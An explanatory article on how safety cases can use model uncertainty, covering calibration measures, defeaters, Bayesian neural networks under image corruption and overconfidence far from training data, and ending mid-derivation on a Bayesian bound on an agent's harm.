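# How Different Model Families Represent Uncertainty and What Safety Cases Can Claim About It

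## What a safety case claims and how a model's uncertainty is measured

Many machine-learning models attach a confidence score to their outputs. An image classifier may label a photograph "construction sign" with a probability of 0.97, and a chatbot may include a confidence of 80% in its answer. Researchers call the study of such scores uncertainty quantification. Builders of safety-critical systems want trustworthy scores so that a car can slow down, or a hospital system can call a doctor, when the model is likely to be wrong. How much people can trust a score depends on how the model produces it and what they want to conclude from it.

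A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence uses nearly the same definition in its official guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of the most capable AI models have also taken an interest since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

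### A safety case for a car that reads road signs

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a highway pilot, a function that drives a car on the motorway and has to hand control back to the driver at construction sites. The function detects a site by its roadside sign, so a missed sign is a hazard. Herd and Burton trained a neural network on a German collection of traffic-sign photographs and tested it on 12,629 more. The network identified 470 of the 480 that showed construction signs.

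A safety case around that network could start from the top claim that the highway pilot hands over control reliably enough before construction sites. The claim needs a figure for "reliably enough" and a context, such as German motorways and a clean camera. Subclaims that somebody can check one at a time support the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact (such as a test result) that establishes a fact, and an argument as the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

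The same two researchers who trained the sign reader had already drawn up a set of subclaims for machine-learning components. The sign reader can borrow the set from Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, almost unchanged:

- The safety requirements on the network are complete.
- The training and test images represent the roads.
- The design suits the task and includes measures against the errors that remain.
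- The network meets its requirements in testing.
- Engineers can find and fix new problems once the cars are on the road.

The result of 470 signs out of 480 is evidence mainly for the testing subclaim. The model's own uncertainty becomes relevant through the design, which might include a runtime monitor to guard against remaining errors. The monitor would track the network's confidence and alert the driver when it drops below a threshold, so the car's safety would depend partly on how reliable that confidence is.

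A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, or why its evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater, which begins with "unless", is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A recorded drive on which the car missed several signs would rebut the claim about the sign reader directly. Wrong labels on the test photographs would undermine the evidence. The objection that still photographs show little about whether a moving car reads a sign in time would undercut the step from evidence to claim.

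*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, argues that assessors should search a safety case's argument for defeaters as vigorously as engineers search a system for hazards, partly because people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges, and every claim above it, unsupported.

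Safety cases for AI face defeaters that were rare in older engineering. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may update the model without telling the system's owner. Earlier measurements of the model's confidence then describe a version no longer in use. Feakins and colleagues object to the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, the case accompanies a system from early design to decommissioning, while cases for frontier AI mostly argue, at release, that tests found nothing wrong.

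### The model's doubt and the assessor's doubt

Two uncertainties are now in play. The model's uncertainty is about an output: is this a construction sign? The assessor's is about the argument: do these tests show that the car is safe? Burton and Herd call the assessor's kind assurance uncertainty, and they locate it with a formula. Let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ satisfies the assumptions in the safety case, and $G(i, M(i))$ that the model's output on it meets the safety requirement. Let $P(i)$ be the probability of meeting that input on the road. The system is acceptably safe if

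$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC,$$

where $AC$ is the success rate that the acceptance criteria demand. Nobody can compute the left-hand side, because nobody has $P$ for real traffic. Engineers count successes on a test set, and often they count a stand-in such as correct labels, since the requirement itself (no hazardous action) is hard to observe during development. Assurance uncertainty is the lack of knowledge about how far the counted rate lies from the real one.

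Herd and Burton tried to estimate the size of that gap for the sign reader. Finding 470 of 480 signs gives a rate of 98%, but with only 480 examples, the 95% interval around that rate extends down to 95.6%. They then discounted the result for errors in the network's stated probabilities, which lowered the bottom of the interval to 94%. They also discounted it for combinations of weather, light and road surface missing from the test data. If the data cover 99% of the listed combinations, the bottom falls to about 91%; if they cover 90%, it falls to about 70%. The sample-size step is ordinary statistics. The other discounts follow from the rules of the logic they chose, and they acknowledge that further work has to show how well the results track real statistical uncertainty. The direction of the correction is therefore better supported than the exact figures.

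A model's high confidence does not by itself settle the assessor's doubt, because a network could output 0.99 for every sign regardless of how often it is right.

### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use weather forecasting as an example. It rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Let $p(x)$ be the prediction for case $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster is calibrated if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)=v]=v$ for every value $v$ that the forecaster uses.

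Calibration makes decisions simpler. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9, so carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, that rule is the best one for someone who has only the forecast, even if a better forecaster exists. An engineer setting a runtime monitor's threshold would want the same assurance.

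Real models miss perfect calibration, so people measure by how much. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

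where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, each bin holds half the predictions, and the ECE is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0=0.05$. This seemingly small error comes entirely from the confident predictions, the ones a system acts on without asking for help, which are wrong 20% of the time instead of the expected 10%. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

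"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still lower its loss by pushing probabilities towards 1, and a larger network has more capacity to do that. The paper suggests this as a cause of the overconfidence but does not claim to have proven it.

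The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 predictions at 0.82, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.88, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is off by eight points in each group. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel within a bin like this. Narrower bins reduce the problem, but each then holds fewer predictions, so chance errors grow.

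Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem about the squared version of the ECE. If a model's scores fill some interval around a value $c$, then any estimator has a worst-case error of at least $c(1-c)/2$, or 1/8 for $c=0.5$, however large the sample. Only assumptions about the data can remove this limit. Their proposed measure, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each one's error (outcome minus confidence) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring predictions are unrelated and average out, while shared overconfidence remains. In expectation, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and with enough data it comes close to it unless miscalibration varies sharply between neighbouring confidence levels. Most published ECE figures still use bins,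 and they are hard to use as evidence when reported without the bins and sample size.

### Calibrated and still misleading

In the 200-prediction example, 140 of the answers are right, which is 70%, so a model that outputs 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Gopalan and Hu point out that, in general, always predicting the average outcome is calibrated.

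The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2.$$

The overconfident model has a Brier score of 0.205 and the constant model 0.21, so the two measures rank the models differently. The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because its probabilities distinguish the stronger group of answers from the weaker. Lowering its 0.9s to 0.8, which matches the accuracy of those answers, improves its score to 0.20. Herd and Burton use the Brier score as a measure of calibration, which is slightly imprecise. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's (2026) survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the score rewards both calibration and sharpness, which is the tendency to give probabilities far from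 the average.

The Brier score belongs to the proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the check takes one line. If the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $r$, the expected penalty is

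$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $r=q$. Plain absolute error fails the test. With $q=0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 costs 0.42 on average and a report of 1 costs only 0.3, so exaggeration pays. The logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on is proper too.

Averages can also hide differences between conditions. Suppose the sign reader outputs 0.9 for every construction sign, is right every time by day and 80% of the time by night, and half the test images come from each. Overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is again zero, but the error rate at night is 20%, twice the 10% implied by an output of 0.9. Calibration permits this because it only requires the model's probabilities to be right on average over the inputs that the model treats alike, and *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) shows that a model can ignore part of its input and remain calibrated.

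In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) give a medical version, in which patients with the same score include one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. They found such hidden differences in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the data had shifted. Their method gives a lower bound on these differences, so it can reveal a hidden subgroup but cannot rule one out. Multicalibration, a stricter standard that Gopalan and Hu also describe, requires calibration within each subgroup on a chosen list. It would cover day and night, but not a subgroup missing from the list.

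### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

A poor Brier score can mean that the outcome is random or that the model has failed to learn a real pattern, and the score alone doesn't show which. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Someone who has watched a fair die for an hour, for example, predicts the next throw no better than a newcomer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A visitor who doesn't know when the last bus leaves, for example, can check the timetable. More data of the same kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

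Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variation can count as either kind depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, if a sign reader has no information about the light, the difference between its day and night errors appears as noise, but with a light sensor it can learn that difference. Many methods still report a separate figure for each kind, usually by applying an entropy formula to several predictions for one input.

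Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. For example, a commuter who learned how long a drive takes during the school holidays will probably underestimate it when school resumes in September. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike the training data, such as a tennis ball on a supermarket scale that recognises fruit. Shift can occur without OOD inputs. If winter raises the share of night driving from half to three quarters, the sign reader's accuracy drops to 85% and its confidence of 0.9 is five points too high, even though every image resembles those in the training data.

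### Five claims about uncertainty

A safety case that relies on a model's uncertainty can claim at least five different things about it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Confidence matches accuracy on a named population of inputs | Labelled cases from that population; ECE with its bins stated, Brier score, results by subgroup |
| Ranking | Errors tend to get lower confidence than correct answers, so rejecting the least confident cases lowers the error rate | Labelled cases; a curve of the error rate among accepted cases as the system rejects more |
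| Detection | Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs often enough to trigger a fallback | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs; missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use |
| Separation | The epistemic and aleatoric figures measure ignorance and noise respectively | Experiments that vary noise and the amount of training data independently |
| Coverage | A set or interval contains the truth at least a stated fraction of the time | Counts on fresh cases, and reasons to think that future cases resemble them |

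A model can succeed on one row and fail on the next. The model that always outputs 0.7 is calibrated but cannot rank cases, because they all tie. Halving every confidence of a calibrated model preserves its ranking but ruins its calibration. Good ranking does not indicate good detection either. A network can rank its ordinary mistakes well and still give 0.99 to a kind of sign that was in neither its training data nor the ranking test. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from experiments with shifted data that calibration on familiar inputs is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

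Detection can succeed without separation. If a score rises equally for unfamiliar signs and muddy ones, it triggers the fallback in both cases. That may be all the car needs, but engineers cannot use the score to decide whether to collect more data or clean the camera. Separation does not guarantee coverage either. If a model estimates the distance to a sign and gives the correct standard deviations for noise and for ignorance, an interval of two combined standard deviations on each side contains the truth about 95% of the time when the errors follow a bell curve. When the shape of the errors is unknown, the guarantee is only that the interval contains the truth at least 75% of the time. Coverage also has the day-and-night problem, because 90% on average can mean 100% by day and 80% by night. Conformal prediction, which uses a model's outputs to build prediction sets with a finite-sample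 coverage guarantee, has the same problem because its guarantee is an average over inputs.

The detection claim has the most awkward defeaters, which Burton and Herd describe for a network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers need a full description of normal inputs to say which ones are out of distribution, but nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Real out-of-distribution inputs are rare, so tests have to rely on synthetic or altered images. It may also be unclear how many dangerous errors come from out-of-distribution inputs, so even a good detector might do little to reduce the failure rate. Part of Burton and Herd's remedy is to simplify the task by having the car detect any obstacle, human or not, and restricting the conditions in which it drives.

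### Four ways to produce the number

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one fixed setting, and its prediction is an average over many plausible settings. A Bayesian network is a different thing, a graph of how variables depend on one another, which some assessors use to score their confidence in a safety argument. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task. Engineers average their predictions and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the measured uncertainty is about a value estimate, the agent's prediction of the total future reward from a state or action. A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage when asked, and it generates that statement as text, just as it generates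 the answer.

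## Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

Two networks can label every training photograph correctly and still label a new one differently. Ordinary training selects one of them, while Bayesian inference averages their predictions, weighting each network by how plausible it is given the data.

### From a prior to an average over networks

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that engineers choose before training. A common choice is an independent bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

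$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. This step is Bayesian model averaging:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability. A gives the training labels a probability of 0.9 and B gives them 0.3, so the posterior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If A gives a probability of 0.9 that a new photograph contains a construction sign and B gives 0.1, the average is $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$. Averaging the two different predictions lowers the confidence from A's 0.9, which is how the method is supposed to express ignorance.

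Standard training corresponds roughly to keeping only the most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The prior then acts as a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight that doesn't help fit the data towards zero.

### What engineers compute instead

The average over two settings can be written in one line, but a real network has hundreds of thousands of weights or more, and the integral has no closed form. Trying every combination of ten values for each of just twenty weights would take $10^{20}$ evaluations. All practical Bayesian networks therefore approximate the posterior, and the approximations differ enough to change the conclusions.

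Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sample networks from the posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. The particle gets a random push, moves in many small steps that follow the slope, and stops. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the error the steps introduce, and each accepted stopping point is one sampled network. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, so researchers use HMC as a reference.

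Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, usually bell curves, and looks for the member that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the prior. The common mean-field version treats every weight as independent of the others, so it needs little compute but leaves out most of the posterior's shape.

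Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. It repeats a prediction with an ordinary trained network, switching off a different random set of units each time, and treats the results as if they came from posterior samples. The Laplace approximation also starts with a trained network. It centres a bell curve on the trained weights and sets the curve's width from the curvature of the posterior there, so the curve is narrower for weights where a small change would worsen the fit more.

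### The more faithful method does worse

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) studied how Bayesian averaging behaves when the approximation is as accurate as available computing allows. They ran HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 512 specialized processors. Each sampled network took about 70,000 steps through the training data, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes over it. They present the method as a research tool and call it impractical for most applications.

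The Bayesian neural networks did better than the comparison networks on ordinary test images but worse on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
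| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a cheaper sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On some corruptions, the gap is much larger than average. At the strongest level of pixelation, which turns a picture into coarse blocks, HMC scored 44% and a single trained network scored 69%. People can still recognize the pictures at this level.

HMC's poor robustness to corruption seems to come from its fidelity to the posterior rather than from a failure to sample it well. Nobody can prove that a run of HMC has visited all the important regions of the posterior, and some weights in this run failed a standard convergence check. But the predictions mostly passed it, with separate runs agreeing closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities. Izmailov and colleagues also found that, among samplers that need less computation, those whose predictions matched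 HMC's better were less robust to corruption than the cruder one.

A Bayesian network's low accuracy on corrupted images would matter less if its confidence fell with its accuracy, because something else could then take over. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a smaller network. On average across the corruptions, HMC had lower calibration error than a single network, but under heavy corruption its error was much higher than a deep ensemble's. For the strongest pixelation and for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, HMC was worse than the single network in calibration as well as accuracy.

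### Weights that the data never touch

The same paper offers an explanation, and its simplest case involves handwritten digits. In MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, the pixels in the corners are black in every image. Call them dead pixels and give black the value zero. In a fully connected network, unit $j$ of the first layer computes

$$z_j=\phi\Bigl(\sum_i x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Bigr),$$

where $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to the unit, $b_j$ a constant and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function.

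If pixel $i$ is dead, the product $x^i w_{ij}$ is zero for every training image, whatever the weight. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on $w_{ij}$ at all. Write $W_{\text{rest}}$ for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of them, the posterior splits in two:

$$p(W\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;\underbrace{p(\mathcal{D}\mid W_{\text{rest}})\,p(W_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{no }w_{ij}\text{ in it}}\;\cdot\;p(w_{ij}).$$

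So the posterior for $w_{ij}$ is exactly its prior. The sixty thousand training images contain no information about this weight, and each sampled network gets a random value for it, drawn from the prior's bell curve. The MAP solution instead sets the weight to zero, the peak of the prior.

The difference between the MAP network and the sampled networks does not show on clean test digits, where the corner pixels are zero. Noise or a bright background makes these pixels nonzero. The MAP network still multiplies them by zero, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. In the MNIST experiments the prior's standard deviation was 0.1, so if 100 such pixels rise to a value of 1, their combined contribution to a single unit has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$.

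Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel this noise, even though the random weights are as often negative as positive. The noise would cancel in a linear model, but neural networks commonly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0,z)$. For a $z$ that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about 0.4. The noise therefore shifts the average output, and later layers were never trained to deal with that shift.

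The result extends beyond always-black pixels, which are rare outside MNIST and easy to crop. It holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior. For convolutional networks, which scan an image through a small window, the relevant combinations are those within a window-sized patch. Natural images are smooth, so many of these combinations are nearly constant, and pixel noise disturbs all of them.

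Two checks support the account. Along directions in which the MNIST images barely vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along those directions, the Bayesian average performed worse and the MAP network was barely affected, whereas noise along the directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally. The account also implies that shifting a digit sideways should be harmless to a convolutional network, because the small patches stay the same, and the convolutional Bayesian network did perform well on shifted digits.

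This also explains why worse approximations of the posterior can be safer. A deep ensemble averages several networks that are each close to a MAP solution, so each has small weights in the quiet directions. Dropout starts from one such network. Mean-field variational inference treats weights as independent, so it cannot represent most of the unconstrained combinations. With Gaussian noise on MNIST, the fully connected MAP network scored 70.6%, mean-field inference 62.5% and HMC 43.2%. With changed brightness, mean-field inference scored highest, at 68.9%, and HMC scored 22.3%. A variational method whose Gaussian allowed for dependence between weights would have the same flaw as HMC.

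Scarce data produces the same weakness because few examples leave many directions unconstrained. When trained on 50 digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP network reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%. This counts against the common recommendation to use Bayesian methods for small datasets, though the result comes from one small network and one dataset.

### Repairing the prior

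If the trouble is a wide prior in directions that the data leave alone, one can narrow the prior there. For a fully connected network, the *Dangers* paper proposes an "empirical covariance" prior, EmpCov for short, on the first layer's weights:

$$p(w^1)=\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Here the inputs $x_i$ have mean zero, $\Sigma$ measures how much they vary in each direction, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. In directions where the training data do not vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. Sampled weights in those directions stay close to zero, as they do in a MAP network.

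The new prior improved accuracy across most corruptions and brought the Bayesian networks roughly level with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian average was still less accurate than a single network. In another test, ten pixels revealed the correct class during training but were absent afterwards. These pixels formed one of the strongest patterns in the training data, so the new prior allowed large weights on them, and the accuracy of a fully connected network fell from 90.8% with the ordinary prior to 87.0%.

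The repair makes the network ignore directions in which the training images varied little. This helps when the change is dirt on a lens. But a runtime monitor could miss an unfamiliar object that differs from the training images mainly in those directions, because the network's confidence need not drop.

In *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) considered it disappointing for Bayesian inference that EmpCov only matched ensembles. Their method, ShiftMatch, modifies the data passing through the network and keeps the prior and the trained samples unchanged. At every layer, it measures the mean and spatial correlations of the activations for a batch of test images, then transforms the activations so that both match the training data. A uniform blur, for example, changes correlations between neighbouring pixels in a regular way, so the transformation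 can undo it.

ShiftMatch raised accuracy at the highest corruption level by 24.6% when Wang and Aitchison applied it to the HMC samples from the 2021 reference study, and by 12.4% when they applied it to ensembles. They describe it as perhaps the first Bayesian method that convincingly beats plain deep ensembles under corruption. The comparison is a little uneven, as they acknowledge, because ShiftMatch uses a batch of images with the same corruption and the plain ensemble does not. A hospital could collect such a batch from a day's scans on one faulty machine, but a car hit by a single splash of mud would have fewer such images.

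### Confidence far from the data

Corrupted photographs still resemble the training images. Researchers have also studied how confidence changes as inputs become less and less like anything in the training set, and Bayesian methods have done better in those studies.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ordinary ReLU networks get this badly wrong. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region its raw scores are a linear function plus a constant. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From there on the scores $f_k(\alpha x)$ of the different classes change at constant rates, and unless two classes have identical rates, one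 class pulls ahead without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

for the winning class $k$. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network after training, does not help, since the gap still grows without limit.

The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. It does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The result is more worrying for inputs without natural limits. For images, Hein and colleagues proposed a change to training that rewards low confidence on noise images, including the nearby variations that raise confidence most.

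Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes a Laplace approximation on the last layer alone puts a ceiling on the confidence. Let $\phi$ be the features that the earlier layers extract from an input, $\mu$ the trained weights of the last layer and $\Sigma$ now the covariance of the bell curve around them. An ordinary network applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns a score into a probability, to $\mu^{\top}\phi$. Averaging over the bell curve replaces that score with approximately

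$$z=\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi}}.$$

As the features grow, the numerator and the square root in the denominator both grow in proportion, so the ratio levels off. The confidence therefore stays below $\sigma\bigl(\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\bigr)$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the approximation is most certain. Because $z$ has the same sign as the original score, the network's choice of class never changes.

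Even when a Bayesian network's confidence is capped below one, the cap can be high. Suppose an ordinary input has $\mu^{\top}\phi=2$ and $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi=1$. The plain network's confidence is 0.88 and the Bayesian one's is 0.84. If the features are multiplied by 100, the plain network's confidence is 1 to many decimal places and the Bayesian one's rises to 0.96, so the Bayesian network is more confident on a meaningless input than on the ordinary one. To get low confidence far from the training data, engineers have to widen the bell curve by raising the prior variance, which also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on random noise.

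In tests on extreme noise, the Laplace step worked well for two-class problems. It cut the average confidence of a network for two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For two MNIST digits, average confidence on the noise fell from 100% to 67.5%. But it also fell on the ordinary digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%, while accuracy stayed the same. At most one of those two averages can match the accuracy, so the change that improved detection may have worsened calibration.

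The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. With ten CIFAR-10 classes, confidence on extreme noise dropped from 98.7% to 17.4%. With ten MNIST classes, it stayed at 99.9%, and only a more computationally demanding Laplace approximation over all layers lowered it to 55.6%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar guarantee without Bayesian methods, by adding an extra class that dominates as inputs move away from the data.

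The gains are much smaller on real unfamiliar images, which are a harder test than scaled-up noise. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one; guessing scores 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, and the last-layer method raised the score from 0.958 to 0.964. In the HMC study, which used a different network, the full Bayesian average scored 0.881 on house numbers and 0.857 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training data. It slightly beat a deep ensemble on both datasets, while a purpose-built detector scored 0.991 on house numbers and 0.882 on CIFAR-100.

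### Rankings that change with the sample

An engineer choosing among these methods would normally consult a benchmark, such as the large 2019 comparison under distribution shift that favoured deep ensembles. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked how far such rankings hold when training data are scarce.

They compared six methods, including dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles, on one synthetic and four real datasets where the task is to predict a number, such as the strength of concrete. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 different training sets, trained every method from scratch on each, and scored the predicted distributions with a proper scoring rule. They then used a statistical model of the 50 scores to calculate the probability that one method is really better than another.

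On the synthetic data, the probability that dropout is better than deep ensembles was 0.014 with 30 examples and 1.000 with 50. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was 1.000 with 50 examples and 0.019 with 200, so the winner again changed as the data grew. On the concrete data, it was 0.450 with 200 examples, and which method was better remained unclear even with 500.

A single run with 50 training examples also gives little information about coverage. Zhan and colleagues measured how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value. Across training sets of that size, this share had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 points for SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training.

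The study used small networks on small tables of numbers, so it doesn't overturn results from image benchmarks with tens of thousands of examples. But it weakens a common assumption in safety arguments, that the method that did best on a published benchmark is also the best choice for the team's own data. A medical team with 200 patients would have to compare the methods on its own data, over several resampled training sets, and might still be unable to tell which is best.

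### A bound on harm from competing theories

So far the posterior has been over the weights of a classifier. Some AI safety researchers want to use a posterior over theories of how the world works to decide whether an AI system may take an action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematical core of this idea.

They explain it with a committee whose members hold theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Bayesian averaging corresponds to a vote, which fails if the member with the correct theory is outvoted when she warns of harm. Listening to whichever member predicts the most harm is safe, because that prediction is at least as high as hers. But it is paralysing if some members hold far-fetched theories, so membership has to depend on each theory's posterior probability.

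Let $\tau$ be a theory, $\tau^*$ the true one, $D$ the data so far, $x$ the situation and proposed action, and $H=1$ the event of harm. The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the list of theories is countable, that no two theories on it make identical predictions, and that the prior gives the true theory some positive probability. Choose the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes the product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Then, once there are enough data,

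$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D).$$

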